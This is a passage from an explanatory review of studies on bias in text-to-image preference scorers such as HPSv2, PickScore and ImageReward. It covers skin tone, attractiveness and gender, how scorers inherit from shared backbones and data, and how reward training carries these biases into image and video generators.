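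### Changing only the lightness of skin

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* tries to remove that problem by comparing each picture only with edited copies of itself. In each copy, the skin is 5, 10 or 15 points lighter or darker, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and nothing else is changed. The paper then subtracts the original's score from each copy's. The pictures were 210 real photos from FairFace and 54 faces generated by SDXL, and the prompt was always "a photo".

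On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave the original picture nearly the highest score and versions with lighter or darker skin lower scores, so the scores form an upside-down U on a graph. The study calls this a fidelity preference because the scorer penalises departures from the original picture. If a scorer favoured lighter skin, its score would keep rising as the skin got lighter. The study measures any remaining lean towards lighter or darker skin with the asymmetry, which is negative when darkening the skin scores better than lightening it.

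The study also picked the highest-scoring of four versions of each face and measured how much darker or lighter its skin was than that of a randomly selected version. It measured skin tone using an angle from dermatology, with lower values meaning darker skin. An asterisk marks figures that are not statistically significant.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, SDXL faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Best-of-4 change, SDXL faces | Best-of-4 change, real faces |
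|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

An audit of skin-tone bias can give opposite results on SDXL's faces and on real ones. The LAION predictor appeared to strongly favour dark skin on SDXL's faces, but on real faces the asymmetry reversed and was about a seventh of the size. HPSv2's asymmetry also reversed, and best-of-4 selection switched from darker to lighter skin.

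To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, the study applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. Scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore fell by about as much as they had when the skin was changed. The other two scorers did not clearly show this pattern, and PickScore gave higher scores to heavily blurred pictures, so "fidelity preference" describes at most two of the four scorers.

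The study calls HPSv2's response negligible because it is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. That comparison is misleading because the two scorers use different scales. Typical HPSv2 scores are around 0.3, while the LAION predictor's scale runs from 1 to 10. HPSv2 was the only scorer whose response differed reliably between racial groups. Lightening raised its scores for White and Middle Eastern faces, while darkening raised them for Black faces. That is a real difference in treatment, but maximising HPSv2 scores would not turn a Black person White.

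The explanation for the SDXL result is doubtful too. The study attributes it to changes in lighting and composition when SDXL draws different skin tones. But each picture is compared only with copies of itself, which have the same lighting and composition, so those differences should cancel out. Darkening the skin may instead have improved SDXL's faces, for example by toning down overly bright skin, but nobody has tested this.

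#### Why the two audits can both be right

The lightness test subtracts the original photo's score from the edited copy's, which cancels anything that the person in the photo adds equally to both. If HPSv2 scored every White person 0.02 higher than every Black person, the test would not detect it, and this is the kind of difference Abdel Magid and colleagues were looking for. Race also shows in features and hair, which a change in lightness does not alter. The lightness study notes these limits and states that its results "neither confirm nor refute" those of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

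Its warning about synthetic faces applies to their matched pictures. A skew measured on generated people may disappear on photographs, so these rankings are poor evidence of how HPSv2 would filter real photos. The synthetic result is more relevant to training a generator, because the scorer then rates only generated pictures. If darkening SDXL's faces raises the score for whatever reason, a generator like SDXL can learn to darken them.

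In one audit, selecting SDXL's faces by HPSv2 score favoured darker skin, yet in the other, optimising for HPSv2 turned most Black people White. This also counts against the simple explanation that the drift occurs because HPSv2 rewards lighter skin and the classifier then labels lighter people as White. The audits used different generators and prompts, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that HPSv2 responds to something other than lightness.

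### Raters, pictures or backbone

Neither audit compared different groups of raters, so neither can show that the raters' own race, gender or nationality caused these effects.

Part of the drift comes from the CLIP backbone. Maximising CLIP score, which involves no preference raters, still turned 36% of non-White people White. CLIP score also links gender to occupation, as one would expect after training on web captions. But HPSv2 and PickScore started from the same version of CLIP, and their rates were 89% and 21%, so something in HPSv2's preference data or training probably added to the drift.

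The raters' background need not be the cause. ImageReward's annotators probably read Chinese, yet ImageReward ranked Asian people lowest, the opposite of what a simple preference for one's own group would produce. The annotators may have shared a wider preference for White faces, or they may have been responding to picture quality. If early generators drew White faces with fewer faults, annotators who followed the instruction to reward fidelity would have chosen White faces more often, regardless of their views on race. Nobody has checked how face quality varied by race in these datasets.

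A test of the skew could start with the Chicago Face Database, which Abdel Magid and colleagues used only to classify their results. It contains standardised photographs of real people who stated their own race. Scoring these portraits with HPSv2 would show whether White people get higher scores when no image generator is involved. The people differ in age and looks, but the database includes ratings of their faces that would help to adjust for this.

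To test the optimisation result, researchers would need to fine-tune a generator on each score and have raters judge the race of the people pictured, without telling the raters which pictures were made before the training. They would also need a control that changes the generator as much as training on the scores does, but in an arbitrary direction.

Finding the cause would take the same kind of test as for the LAION predictor, in which two groups of raters judge the same pictures and a separate scorer is trained on each group's choices. If image generators trained with the two scorers turned Black doctors White at the same rate, the difference between the groups would not be the cause. Retraining the scorers on only pairs in which both faces were equally well drawn would then show how much of the drift came from differences in drawing quality.

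## How image preference models treat attractive faces and deliberately ugly pictures

The audits of race and gender started from finished scorers, so they could only guess at what the raters had done. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, three researchers at the University of Southampton first had people rank faces, then looked for the same preference in scorers and in pictures optimised for high scores.

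### What people rank highly when they rank faces

The team recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept the answers of 47. Each person saw 20 sets of four faces and ranked the faces within each set. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "your aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

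The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set. Neither has a generator's faults, so participants should have little reason to prefer one on fidelity. For each participant, the team subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when told to judge aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The evidence for a link with trustworthiness was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

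Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Real photographs also differ in quality. Good lighting improves a portrait and flatters the person in it, so some participants may have been responding to the photography. None of the real photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but that rules out only the worst ones.

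A simulated leaderboard gives a better idea of the size of the preference than the p-values do. Sites such as LMArena rank image generators by Elo rating, which is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. A lead of d points means winning a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. The team simulated contests between real and generated faces from its participants' rankings, selecting the faces by how attractive participants had found them. The win rates below are calculated from the published ratings.

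| Contest | Instruction | Elo lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Fidelity | 117 | 66% |
| | Aesthetic | 131 | 68% |
| Attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | Fidelity | −3 | 50% |
| | Aesthetic | 24 | 53% |

The first contest was deliberately lopsided, with average attractiveness ratings of 67.9 and 34.1. The ratings in the second were much closer, at 63.5 and 53.7. The researchers present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, but they did not measure distortion in a real leaderboard.

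### How much the wording matters

The preference for attractive faces was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but this result is less secure than the others. The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect also looks small, since changing the wording moved the win rate in the simulated contests by only two to four percentage points. Attractive generated faces still won about two-thirds of the time when people ranked by fidelity.

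The researchers tested the wording because it differs across existing datasets. Pick-a-Pic asked people which picture they personally preferred. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, expected that "visual attractiveness" might influence HPSv2's annotators. ImageReward's instructions put more emphasis on fidelity, and ImageReward favoured attractive faces less than the other preference models did.

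But ImageReward's fidelity ratings also covered beauty, because Xu and colleagues instructed annotators to give the top mark to pictures that had no errors and were "beautiful and coordinated". The annotators also had to rate each picture before ranking any, which may have made them look more carefully. In the Southampton study, people who took longer showed less preference for attractive faces, though this trend was not statistically significant. ImageReward's different backbone, BLIP, could also explain part of the result.

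### The same preference in the scorers

To see which facial features raise a score, the team edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with an image model that can strengthen or weaken one labelled attribute at a time. They made four edits of each portrait for each of 40 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "attractive", which produced 16,000 pictures. Seven scorers rated the pictures against the prompt "a photo of a face". One scorer was MPS, another model trained on people's choices between generated pictures.

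| Scorer | Attribute most correlated with the score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive (level with pointy nose) | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP score | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

For ImageReward, "attractive" ranked fourth among the attributes, with a correlation of 0.30. It was not in the top five for CLIP score or the LAION predictor. When the prompt was a language model's description of each picture, the correlations with attractiveness generally fell. ImageReward's disappeared, but the other four preference models still gave attractive faces higher scores.

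CLIP's result helps with a question the race audits left open. If CLIP does not strongly favour attractive faces, then PickScore and HPSv2.1, which are built on it, probably got that preference from their later training on people's choices. The study appears to have used OpenAI's original CLIP, so testing the exact version each scorer started from would make this conclusion firmer.

The LAION predictor complicates the explanation because it also learned from people's ratings, although the study treats it as a control without human preference data. If people always reward attractive faces, some of that preference should have reached the predictor. Perhaps it did not because the raters seldom compared two portraits side by side. The study finds no pattern in the attributes that most affected the predictor's scores, but blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows raised them, while a moustache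 lowered them. This may reflect a preference for women's faces, which would fit the high scores Taylor and colleagues found for pictures with "woman" in the caption.

Editing one attribute can change others or alter the picture's quality, so the team also scored real photographs with HPSv3, the only one of these preference models it considered suitable for them. Scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of their variation. This share is modest, but attractiveness was still the best predictor among CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes.

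#### Would more varied raters help?

Since at least 1972, psychologists have studied the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. If raters everywhere share this tendency, recruiting a more diverse pool would not remove it from a scorer. But those raters might disagree about which faces are attractive, and a scorer trained on their choices could favour a wider range of faces.

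The available evidence doesn't settle this, because the study does not report where its participants lived and did not compare groups. The preference seems unlikely to come simply from men choosing pictures of attractive women, since women made up more than half of HPSv3's new annotators and 32 of the 57 contractors Wu and colleagues employed for HPSv2.

### Asking for an unattractive face

To test how this preference affects a generator, the team gave three models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to optimise the starting noise for a higher HPSv2.1 score. They then measured the faces with a separate model that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1.

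PixArt-α at first followed the prompt for unattractive faces, and the average predicted attractiveness of its pictures was 0.15. After 20 steps, the average had risen to 0.87 and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. HPSv2.1 was given the prompt, yet it gave higher scores to pictures that contradicted it. SDXL-Turbo followed the prompt less well to begin with, and its predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

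HPSv2.1 may have failed to distinguish "unattractive" from "attractive", since models of this kind often handle negation badly. But that can't be the whole explanation, because optimising for "a photo of a face" also made the faces more attractive. Nearly all the faces that changed age group in these runs became younger, most often moving into the 16-to-24 group.

Fine-tuning had similar effects. The team trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward and a generator of celebrity faces with PickScore, and average predicted attractiveness rose in both. The team also compared 1,000 faces that the celebrity generator made from the same random starts before and after training, and found that they had become younger and more feminine.

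The attractiveness predictor was built on DINOv3, an image model unrelated to the scorers, which avoids using CLIP to judge models related to it. The predictor agreed with the labels on 81% of CelebA photographs held out from its training. Some of the increase may still reflect better drawing, because fine-tuning also removed visible faults and the predictor could have rated faces as more attractive because the pictures were cleaner.

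### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

The team also tried to correct the scores without collecting new judgments. If S is a picture's original score and A is its predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β0 · A + β1

Suppose scores tend to rise by 2 points between the least and the most attractive faces. Setting β0 to −1.6 would subtract 1.6 points from a face with A = 1, 0.8 from one with A = 0.5 and nothing from one with A = 0. The constant β1 shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which picture scores higher.

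To choose the two numbers, the team minimised

(S − Ŝ)² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. In the second, I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its corrected score. It is zero when the two are independent. λ balances the two terms, and the team set it to eight times the variance of the original scores.

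This choice explains why the correction leaves some correlation behind. If scores and attractiveness follow bell curves, the mutual information is about half the squared correlation when the correlation is small. Averaged over the pictures, the penalty for removing a fraction k of the dependence is then proportional to k² + 4(1 − k)². This is lowest at k = 0.8, so the correction should remove about four-fifths of the dependence.

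For HPSv3 scores of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09, close to the 0.07 that the calculation predicts. The team tried the correction with four scorers and five generators, fitting it on 1,000 pictures from each generator and testing it on another 9,000. Correlations that had ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 fell to between −0.01 and 0.11.

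This is an easy fix for ranking the outputs of a known generator. It is much less clear that the corrected scores would work as a reward, because the team did not train or optimise anything with them. A generator trained on them could raise its reward by making pictures that the attractiveness predictor wrongly marks as unattractive. Training could also lead to pictures unlike the 1,000 used to fit the correction, and the same β0 might be too large or too small for them.

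The attractiveness predictor also reflects the judgments of the annotators who labeled its training data, so if they underrated a face, the correction would subtract too little from its score. If a generator draws attractive faces with fewer faults, subtracting attractiveness also removes some of the credit for good drawing. The correction is meant only for prompts that don't mention looks. A developer would have to switch it off when a user asks for an attractive face, and it would not by itself make a scorer reward an unattractive face when a user asks for one.

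### When the whole picture should be ugly

A preference model may reward beauty even when the prompt asks for something else, and faces are one case of this problem.

Guo and colleagues tested the scorers on pictures that were meant to look wrong. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, add unpleasant or unconventional qualities drawn from the descriptions of bad pictures in another scorer's annotation guidelines, such as gloomy lighting, clashing colours or a chaotic composition. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption. Each scorer rated both pictures against the altered caption, and Guo and colleagues counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted it better.

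| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS v1 | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched the prompt and 11.56 to the clean one. BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, did best, so the prompts weren't too complicated for models of this size.

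Among the preference models, PickScore and HPS v1 came closest to them. Both were trained on people's judgments of pictures made from their own prompts. Someone who asked for a gloomy picture presumably chose the gloomy one, while a hired annotator had no such wish. The scorers differ in other ways, but the result fits Kirstain and colleagues' argument that the person who wrote the prompt is the best judge. PickScore also had one of the strongest biases towards attractive faces, which shows that this fault is partly separate from ignoring requests for ugliness.

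HPSv3 did worse than chance. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its annotator filters, which removed disagreements that would have reflected unconventional taste. The filters may have contributed, but HPSv3 also has a different backbone and more training data than the other scorers. It predicts the choices of Pick-a-Pic's volunteers well, so accuracy on typical requests is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on unusual ones.

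#### Who decided which picture fitted

Qwen3-VL supplied both the prompts and the reference answers, so any quirk in how it interprets a phrase such as "muddy colour" could have affected both. Guo and colleagues compared its ratings with people's and found a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also had GPT-5-Chat choose between the pictures. Its choices matched Qwen3-VL's on 85.3% of pairs, even though they counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the original picture.

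These checks make it very unlikely that bad reference answers caused HPSv3's result. HPSv3 is also built on an earlier Qwen model, so a bias shared by Qwen models should have raised its agreement with those answers.

The high scores in the table deserve more caution. The published figures imply that the deliberately ugly picture was the right answer in at least about nine in ten pairs, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have done about as well as CLIP. The test shows that HPSv3 favors the more attractive picture even when the prompt asks for an ugly one, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP follows the prompt.

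### Angry faces and famous paintings

Guo, Qian and colleagues report a narrower test in a 2026 conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They edited faces to show a negative emotion and checked whether each scorer preferred the edited face to a happy one when the prompt asked for the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
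| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the happy face 81% of the time. ImageReward's results are close to what its annotators' instructions would produce. Xu and colleagues told annotators to treat pictures that cause "psychological discomfort" as harmful, and harmlessness usually outranked fit to the text. An annotator who found a terrified face disturbing would have had to mark it down even if the prompt asked for terror. ImageReward started from BLIP, which did well on this test, so preference training probably caused most of ImageReward's decline.

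The evidence from paintings is less persuasive. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1. Guo and colleagues also tested about 10,000 artworks, which some scorers rated below pictures from early generators such as DALL-E mini.

The Matisse is a brightly coloured beach scene, so its low score can't come from a penalty for gloomy images. HPSv3 may do badly on paintings, because it was trained mostly on generated pictures and photographs. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter, since low scores would steer a generator away from these styles either way. That is a fair point about training, but it isn't evidence that HPSv3 favours pretty images. A better test would compare the paintings with generated pictures of the same subjects, using a prompt that names the style.

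### What happened to a generator trained this way

DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, trained on preference scores using Xue and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues gave both generators the ordinary and the altered prompts. To measure conventional polish, they used HPSv3 to score all the pictures against the ordinary prompt. Requesting an unpleasant look lowered Flux Dev's average score by 3.2 points but DanceFlux's by only 1.1. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did, according to Qwen3-VL's ratings. Given prompts for negative emotions, DanceFlux tended to draw neutral or happy faces.

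Stable Diffusion 3.5 changed in a similar way. The altered prompts lowered the original model's polish by 5.2 points, but by only 2.8 points after training on PickScore. After training on GenEval, which rewards drawing the right objects, the drop was still 4.9 points. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than reward training itself.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, another preference-trained model in the Flux family, followed the unpleasant prompts better than Flux Dev did. Guo and colleagues suggest that it stayed more flexible because it started from a rawer model and was trained more lightly, toward a particular taste rather than an average one.

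### Is a pleasing default good enough?

Guo and colleagues argue against the defence that many of these qualities are technical flaws and that a default which pleases most people is a sensible product decision. They say that only a lack of clarity, among the qualities they tested, could count as a flaw, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. They add that other users shouldn't lose control of a creative tool because of the majority's taste, and that an image editor that refused to blur a picture would seem absurd.

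The defence is convincing when a prompt leaves the look open, and Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may reasonably follow general preferences by default. But they tested prompts in which the user described the look, and in that case the description should override the default. Nano Banana's results suggest that a generator can do this. It makes polished pictures from ordinary prompts, yet its HPSv3 scores fell by 9.4 points on the unpleasant prompts, the largest drop of the ten generators tested.

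The practical harm is harder to judge because nobody has measured how often users ask for an ugly, frightening or sad picture and get a pretty one instead. The prompts are also probably more extreme than most real requests, since a language model wrote them and combined several bad qualities in each.

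## How scorers inherit from one another, with one bias traced from raters to video

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward share many of the same parts, some of which were made using earlier scorers. Because the three learned from different groups of people, a developer might mistake them for independent opinions about a picture.

| Dataset or model | What went into it |
|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Web pages, filtered with CLIP |
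| CLIP-H, an open version of CLIP | LAION-5B's English pairs |
| LAION predictor | CLIP, plus ratings of photographs, logos and generated pictures |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | LAION-5B's English pairs, then only those that the LAION predictor scored well |
| HPS v1 | CLIP, plus choices between Stable Diffusion pictures |
| ImageReward | BLIP, plus rankings of Stable Diffusion pictures |
| PickScore | CLIP-H, plus choices between pictures from the Stable Diffusion family |
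| HPSv2 | CLIP-H, plus rankings of pictures, almost half of them from Stable Diffusion |

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the inheritance begins. The team filtered web data with OpenAI's CLIP, then trained new CLIP models on parts of what remained. These models matched or came close to OpenAI's. PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP-H, an open model of this kind. ImageReward is built on BLIP instead, but BLIP was also trained partly on LAION's pairs, so ImageReward is less independent than its different backbone suggests. Even the classifiers that LAION used to label pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images take CLIP embeddings as input.

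Stable Diffusion's developers used the LAION predictor to choose the pictures for most of the model's training. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page, they first trained version 1.4 for 431,000 steps on LAION's English pairs without regard to looks. The remaining steps, more than 60% of the total, used only pictures with a predicted score of about 5 or more.

The inheritance is circular at one point. Schuhmann trained version 2 of the predictor partly on Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, whose pictures came from generators that included an early Stable Diffusion. The predictor then selected the pictures used to train the released version of Stable Diffusion.

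Most of the pictures that later raters judged also came from Stable Diffusion. Kirstain and colleagues showed their volunteers pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of its successor SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wu and colleagues criticised earlier datasets for relying on this one family of models. For HPSv2 they added real photographs and pictures from two unrelated generators, DALL-E 2 and CogView2, but 203,738 of their roughly 430,000 pictures still came from Stable Diffusion.

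### Why agreement between related scorers proves little

Suppose two scorers each pick the better of two pictures 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%. So when they agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart, and the scorers look more reliable in the second case because they never contradict each other.

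Related scorers can share mistakes for two reasons. If the backbone represents two kinds of picture similarly, every scorer that starts from it will separate them poorly. The pictures shown to raters can also cause shared mistakes, because raters can't express a dislike of something that every picture they see shares. If all the available generators gave skin the same waxy finish, no choice between their pictures would teach a scorer to penalise it.

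*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* gives an example of shared error. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 2022, for an attractive face, then gave GPT-Image-2, from 2026, a blurred copy and asked for an unattractive face with the same structure. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's face higher, despite its visible faults. A team that checked its PickScore result against the other three scorers would have found that they all agreed. The researchers picked this one pair to make a point, but it fits the preference for attractive faces that they measured in all four scorers.

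Scorers with common ancestry can still disagree. On Kirstain and colleagues' test of volunteers' choices, PickScore reached 70.5%, HPS v1 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1%, CLIP-H 60.8% and the LAION predictor 56.8%, which is no better than guessing. HPS v1 came closest to PickScore, perhaps because both were trained on judgments by people who saw pictures made from their own prompts. Disagreement between related scorers is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them mispredicts what people would choose.

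A scorer with a new backbone isn't independent of the old one if both are trained on the same ratings. Thoukydidis and hlky (2023), in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, report that hlky retrained the LAION predictor on the same three datasets with a larger version of CLIP. Because both predictors use the same raters' judgments, the new one is a poor check on the old one. Comparing them is still useful, because when they disagree about a painting, the raters can't be the reason.

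A panel of people, or a test such as GenEval that looks for particular objects, would be a better check because it comes from outside the family.

### Where developers still use them

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* describes preference models as routine tools for steering and fine-tuning generators, filtering datasets and evaluating results. It also says that most of the open-weight image generators on LMArena's leaderboard have had some training on human preferences. That training may not have used a scorer, because some methods train a generator directly on people's choices.

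Scorers removed from training can still return at the evaluation stage. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removed the scorer from training, partly to stop the generator from exploiting its errors. Yet one of the paper's main advertised results is that its pictures scored higher on PickScore than those of leading rivals more than 70% of the time. The paper also reports studies with people, which are better evidence.

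The dataset at the start of this chain is also still in use. LAION withdrew the original after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and in 2024 it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) takes its training pictures from that version. The cleaning removed pairs but restored none that had been filtered out using CLIP, so a new generator trained on these pictures still depends on CLIP filtering done years earlier.

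Taylor and colleagues found that researchers use LAION's highest-scoring pictures to fine-tune generators, test training methods and build more datasets. They also cite a company that filtered an internal dataset with the predictor. LAION had recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without a careful study of the resulting biases.

The evidence is much better for research methods, whose papers name their rewards, than for commercial products. Stability AI named LAION as a source for its early models, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, it mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". An outsider can't tell whether the filter was the LAION predictor, a newer scorer or something else. Taylor and colleagues say that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data, possibly because of the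 scrutiny they and LAION have faced, including lawsuits. The inheritance is therefore well documented for the models of 2022 and 2023, but for most commercial generators of 2026 it is at best a reasonable guess.

### From raters' choices to videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* traces a bias in whether a "person" is shown as a man or a woman. It follows the bias from people's choices between pictures, to the scorers trained on those choices, to videos from a generator trained with those scorers.

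The team chose 42 verbs, such as "bake", "fish" and "pray", and combined each with seven ethnic groups. A typical prompt asked for an East Asian person baking cookies in a cozy kitchen. The generator made ten videos for each prompt, and three vision-language models voted on the gender of the person shown. The measure of skew is

(men − women) / (men + women)

The measure is 0 when men and women are equally common and 1 when everyone is a man. At 0.5, there are three men for every woman. In a check on 400 videos, the automatic gender labels agreed closely with people's labels, with a correlation of 0.89.

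The paper gives the same name to a different measure for scorers. The image generator FLUX generated 100 pictures of men and 100 of women for each verb and ethnic group. Each scorer rated them against a prompt that referred only to a "person". The team standardised the scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's, so the result is in standard deviations and can exceed 1. A result of 0.60 means that, if the scores follow bell curves, a random picture of a man outscores a random picture of a woman about two-thirds of the time.

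CLIP scored −0.07 on this measure, a slight lean towards women. The table shows the scorers the team used as rewards, including two it built itself. Before reward training, the generator's skew was 0.80, so men appeared in about 90% of its videos.

| Scorer used as reward | Choices it learned from | Scorer's lean towards men | Skew in videos after training | Share of men in videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
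| HPSv2.0 | Men ahead for 18 of 26 verbs | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| PickScore | Women ahead for 11 of 18 verbs | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Built to prefer men | Men always win | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | Women always win | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The bias keeps the same direction at every stage. The scorer trained on choices that favoured men also favours men, and the generator trained on that scorer produces videos with more men. The videos also changed a lot for a training run of only 200 steps.

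The evidence for bias is weakest for the raters. The team looked at pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman, and counted the verbs for which each gender won more often. If gender had no effect on the raters' choices, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 almost half the time. The count also treats a verb for which men won 51% of comparisons the same as one for which they won 90%.

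The choices in HPSv2's dataset may not reflect a preference for men either. Each pair compares pictures from two sources. If the better generator also drew more men, annotators who cared only about quality would have chosen pictures of men more often.

The evidence that HPSv2.0 itself favours men is stronger. It favours them by a large margin in all seven ethnic groups. PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored the same pictures without favouring men, which suggests that the bias isn't just a result of FLUX drawing men better. The same developers built HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 from the same version of CLIP, so the difference between them probably comes from their preference data or training.

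The last link, from scorer to video, is harder to explain than the paper suggests. The paper attributes the fall in the share of men after training on HPSv2.1 and PickScore to those scorers' preference for women. But in its own tests, neither scorer's average lean differs significantly from CLIP's (p = 0.62 and p = 0.41). HPSv2.1, with a lean of −0.10, also reduced the skew toward men more than the scorer built to prefer women, which had a lean of −0.74. HPSv2.1's average scores on FLUX's pictures therefore didn't predict its effect on the generator.

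A preference for attractive faces could explain the result. When the Southampton researchers optimised plain pictures of faces for HPSv2.1, many men turned into women and very few women turned into men. Training can push a generator towards smooth, youthful faces that are rare in FLUX's ordinary pictures of men and women, and a classifier may then label more of the people as women.

The training clips may also have contributed. During reward training, the generator kept learning from WebVid-10M, a collection of stock footage in which women slightly outnumber men for these verbs (a skew of −0.11). But all five runs used the same collection, so it can't explain why two raised the share of men and three lowered it.

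#### Two released video models

The team also compared two publicly released video generators with the models they were trained from. InstructVideo, trained on HPSv2.0, had a skew of 0.53, against 0.48 for its predecessor. The increase is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

T2V-Turbo's skew was 0.83, up from 0.76 in its predecessor (p = 0.009), even though its developers used HPSv2.1 as a reward, which cut the skew sharply in the team's own experiment. The developers had combined HPSv2.1 with two other scorers that compare videos with text, and these may have outweighed it. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a mixture of rewards from an audit of one of them.

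Reward training also made people's apparent gender more consistent within each video. It stayed the same in every sampled frame of 88.5% of videos before training, and of 98.3% after training on HPSv2.0. The paper warns that this makes stereotypes more persistent. But a person's gender switching partway through a clip is a fault, and fixing it doesn't affect how many men and women appear.

### Scorers trained to prefer men or women

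The strongest causal evidence in the chain comes from two scorers the team built. Both learned from the same 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures, each pairing a man with a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. The team marked the man as the winner in every pair for one scorer and the woman for the other. It also trained both on 537,660 pairs from HPSv2's dataset that contained no faces.

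The pictures, backbone and training were the same, so only the labels can explain why one generator showed men in 98% of its videos and the other in 65%. A preference in the labels can therefore pass through a scorer and change who appears in videos. The leans of +1.53 and −0.74 add little evidence for this, because the team apparently measured them on the pictures it had used for training.

The real raters may not have had the same effect, because real annotators choose women in some pairs and men in others, for many reasons besides gender, while these artificial raters always chose by gender. The team suggests that developers could find a mixture of man-preferring and woman-preferring pairs that gives a balanced generator, but it didn't train any scorers on mixtures. Training scorers on a range of mixtures would show how strong a preference must be before it has a visible effect. To test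 HPSv2's actual raters, researchers could remove the pairs that compare a man with a woman, retrain the scorer and see whether its lean towards men disappears.

The woman-preferring scorer also didn't produce equal numbers of men and women. Training with it took the generator from nine men for every woman to about two. The team chose not to build a neutral scorer, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. Strictly, a neutral scorer would preserve the imbalance, not increase or correct it.

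The paper acknowledges that the same method of using a deliberately biased reward could also remove a group from a generator's output. It says that the people affected should help decide what fair representation means.

### The evidence on race

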